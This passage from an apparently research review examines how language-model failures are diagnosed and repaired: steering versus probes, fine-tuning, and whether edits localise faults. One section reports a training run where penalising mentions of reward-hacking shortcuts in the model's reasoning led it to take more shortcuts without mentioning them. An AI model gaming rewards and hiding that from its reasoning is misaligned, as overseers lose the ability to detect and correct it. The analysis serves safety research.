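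Steerling-8B's results by type of hazard hint at that last possibility. It detected 23 of 38 emergencies (obstetric, paediatric, metabolic, neurological and cardiac ones, and severe allergic reactions), but only 9 of 39 medication problems that mostly depend on combining two facts, such as a drug and a pregnancy or a drug and a kidney condition. If a model never works out that two drugs are dangerous together, steering has no internal warning to strengthen. The phrase list may exaggerate the contrast between emergencies and medication problems, since replies about medication seldom need to mention an ambulance, but a refined list raised Steerling's total only from 51 to 62.

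Basu and colleagues infer that the gap may be a fundamental challenge for steering during generation. Three approaches on two models are a narrow basis for that, especially when one edit had no effect and another worked no better than chance. Their suggestion to use the probe as a separate monitor to flag cases for human review is more promising, because it doesn't require the model to act on its internal states. The probe would still have to work on real messages.

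### Fine-tuning can succeed without revealing the fault

Basu and colleagues also suggest that retraining may succeed where steering fails. Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, found a task where this happens, although we can infer surprisingly little about the fault from that success. They gave a model sketches from computer-aided design, written as lists of shapes and coordinates. The model had to choose one of eight labels for the relation between two shapes, such as "parallel", "tangent" or "no constraint".

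They scored the answers with macro-F1. For each label, F1 combines precision p (the share of the model's uses of the label that are right) and recall r (the share of the label's true cases that the model finds):

F1 = 2pr ÷ (p + r)

Macro-F1 is the average over the eight labels, and 0.125 is the reference level for guessing. These are the results for the three models that Liang and colleagues retrained:

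| | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers | 0.089 | 0.141 | 0.129 |
| Probe, large training set | 0.691 | 0.716 | 0.716 |
| Probe, 400 examples | 0.611 | 0.627 | 0.624 |
| Classifier on the raw geometry, 400 examples | 0.484 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| Model fine-tuned on 400 examples | 0.637 | 0.680 | 0.699 |

Part of the difference between the first two rows, which looks like a large readout failure, is a preference for certain labels. Mistral-7B answered "coincident" 99.8% of the time. Correcting for such preferences raised the best score across all eight models in the study only from 0.344 to 0.380. Steering by adding the difference between two labels' average states rarely produced the intended label, and did so no more reliably than adding random vectors.

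Fine-tuning then raised the scores to about the level of the probes. The method, LoRA, leaves the original weights in place and trains small additions to them, here in all of the model's linear modules. LoRA can change the representations as well as how the model uses them, so Liang and colleagues do not conclude that the models had represented the relations all along and only needed to learn how to output them.

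The reported fine-tuned score is compatible with a repaired readout, with learning the task afresh from the examples, or with a mixture of the two. The probe trained on 400 examples is in effect a new readout attached to unchanged states, and its score would account for 87% to 95% of the improvement from fine-tuning. A readout repair alone could therefore explain nearly all of the gain. But the classifier on the raw geometry, which uses no language model, reaches a score that would account for 61% to 72% of the gain, so much of it could instead come from learning the task afresh.

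Other controls make the probe's score weaker evidence of knowledge. Probes on networks of the same design with random weights scored 0.475 to 0.546. A classifier trained on the raw geometry reached about 0.70 with a large training set. So the relations can be recovered from the input, and pretraining mainly puts them in a form that a simple probe can use. The probe's advantage with only 400 examples suggests that this form is useful.

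Liang and colleagues corrupted the tokens for one shape, restored the clean states at various layers, and found that the *probe's* prediction often recovered. They didn't measure whether the model's own answer recovered, so the experiment doesn't test the readout.

Swapping layers between the original and fine-tuned versions of the model could separate the explanations. A researcher would run the original model up to a middle layer and pass its states to the fine-tuned model's later layers, then do the reverse. If the first hybrid answered correctly, the original states were already good enough, and training had repaired the later processing. If only the second did, training had changed what the early layers encode. Both hybrids might fail if training had changed the two halves to work together. It is also unclear what changed when Yin and colleagues restored refusals in reasoning models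 with 700 safety examples, since a small amount of training can change more than the link between a signal and a reply.

### Editing a fact away from where it is stored

Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the layer where GPT-J seems to store a fact does not predict where an edit will succeed. This may be partly a ceiling effect. Their main editing method, ROME, changes one MLP matrix. At every layer they tried except the last, its edits achieved on average more than 96% of the possible rise in the new answer's probability, which left little variation in success for any measurement to predict. The choice of layer explained nearly all the variation, probably mainly because the last layer did so much worse than the others.

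But Hase and colleagues also tried several editing tasks and methods where success varied more. Two of the tasks resemble a repair more than overwriting a true fact with a false one does. In one, they strengthened a true answer that the model already gave. In the other, they scrambled the subject of the prompt and trained the model to give the right answer anyway. Across all the tasks and methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in success on average, and adding the storage measurement never raised this by more than 3.2 percentage points. The measurement helped most reliably with the scrambled prompts, the task most similar to how the measurement is made.

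One explanation is that many layers could store a given fact, though only some do, and an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) asked whether producing a desired behaviour by editing a chosen location confirms that the location was right. They tested a known method for making a model's answers more truthful on a 7-billion-parameter model. The method uses probes to select 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads and adds a vector to each. Editing the selected heads worked far better than editing random ones, which appears to be strong evidence that the method had found the right location.

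They then replaced the simple vectors with the best edit they could find for each set of heads, training each edit to favour true answers over false ones. With these edits, the selected heads did about as well as retraining all the heads, but the random sets often did too. The earlier difference had come largely from the vectors. The same statistics had been used to choose the heads and to build the vectors, so the vectors were bound to be poor wherever the probes were poor.

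The result even held for single heads. Of 24 chosen at random, five worked about as well as the full retraining, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. If editing the right head always works and editing a random head works five times in 24, a successful edit multiplies the odds that the chosen head is the right one by at most 24 ÷ 5, or 4.8. For sets of 16 heads, the factor is much closer to 1. This argument is strongest for trained edits, which can make a component produce behaviour it never produced before. It is weaker against Chen and colleagues' work on sycophancy, where the patches contained only values that the heads take in ordinary runs.

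Later work finds localisation more useful, at least for some tasks. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating a chosen set of attention heads removes or alters a particular capability. That is evidence that the heads are necessary, but breaking an ability by removing a necessary part is easier than restoring one by editing it. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) notes that studies of knowledge editing and unlearning (training a model to lose certain knowledge) report large advantages for chosen locations over random ones, which conflicts with its own results for other kinds of training. To explain the difference, it proposes that factual knowledge depends mostly on MLPs, whose role changes little during training, while skills that depend on attention move to other components as training proceeds. If so, when a developer locates a fault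 and then retrains the model, the targeted location may no longer matter by the end of the training.

### Penalising the mention of a shortcut

A repair aimed at the wrong place can also make the fault harder to find. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google involving reward hacking, where a model in training takes shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. In one training run, a penalty meant for such shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

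Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and was not part of any production model. Features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common during training. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, we can work out roughly what happened for every 100 shortcuts at the start:

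| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 88.8 | 80.1 |
| Not mentioned | 11.2 | 45.9 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On that assumption, shortcuts the model didn't mention became four times as common, while those it did mention fell by only a tenth. Anyone who judged the repair by the reasoning alone would have seen a 61% improvement, even though the behaviour got worse.

The penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning its shortcuts, since mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view. The published figures don't show that the penalty also caused the 26% rise, because models can learn more shortcuts during training without one. They also don't show whether the model still represented its shortcuts internally when it stopped writing about them. If it did, the penalty had created something like a readout failure,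 and a probe trained on openly described shortcuts might still detect the unmentioned ones.

Dragan and Popa cite the episode as a reason for Google's policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. A repair that better matches the cause would change the reward for the solution so that it no longer favours the shortcut. That is harder because someone must first recognise the shortcut in the solution, and reading the model's open reasoning is one of the best ways to do so.

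### Matching repairs to failures

The table lists the repairs that fit each diagnosis and what a developer risks if the diagnosis is wrong. It includes two faults that start outside the model's processing of a prompt. The risks are partly inferences from the experiments, since few researchers have deliberately applied a repair to the wrong failure.

| Diagnosis | Matching repair | Likely cost of applying it to the wrong failure |
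|---|---|---|
| Encoding: the tokens arrive in an unusable form | Re-encode the input, as GlitchPatch does | The errors remain, and removing tokens from the vocabulary can damage words that worked before |
| Encoding: the model has learned too little of a language | Train on more text in that language, or translate the prompt first | The model may answer harmful requests more fluently and still not refuse them |
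| Computation: the model doesn't carry out a necessary step | Train on examples that need the step, or allow written reasoning | Replies take longer, and some models abandon right answers while reasoning |
| Computation: a signal such as the user's opinion misdirects a later step | Weaken the signal before that step | The model loses whatever else those components do, and the error remains |
| Readout: the scores rank answers correctly but the threshold is wrong | Fit a new threshold on separate examples | If the signal itself is weak, more detections bring more false alarms or needless refusals |
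| Readout: the states contain the answer but the final scores don't reflect it | Steer the states, or retrain the link to the output | With no right answer to express, the edit changes replies arbitrarily and breaks some that were right |
| Training rewards the wrong behaviour | Correct the answer key, or change the reward for the behaviour itself | Retraining costs time and the error remains; a penalty on the written reasoning can hide the behaviour |
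| The software that runs the model is faulty | Reverse the change that caused the fault | Reversing a harmless change costs little, but retraining the model instead leaves the fault in place |
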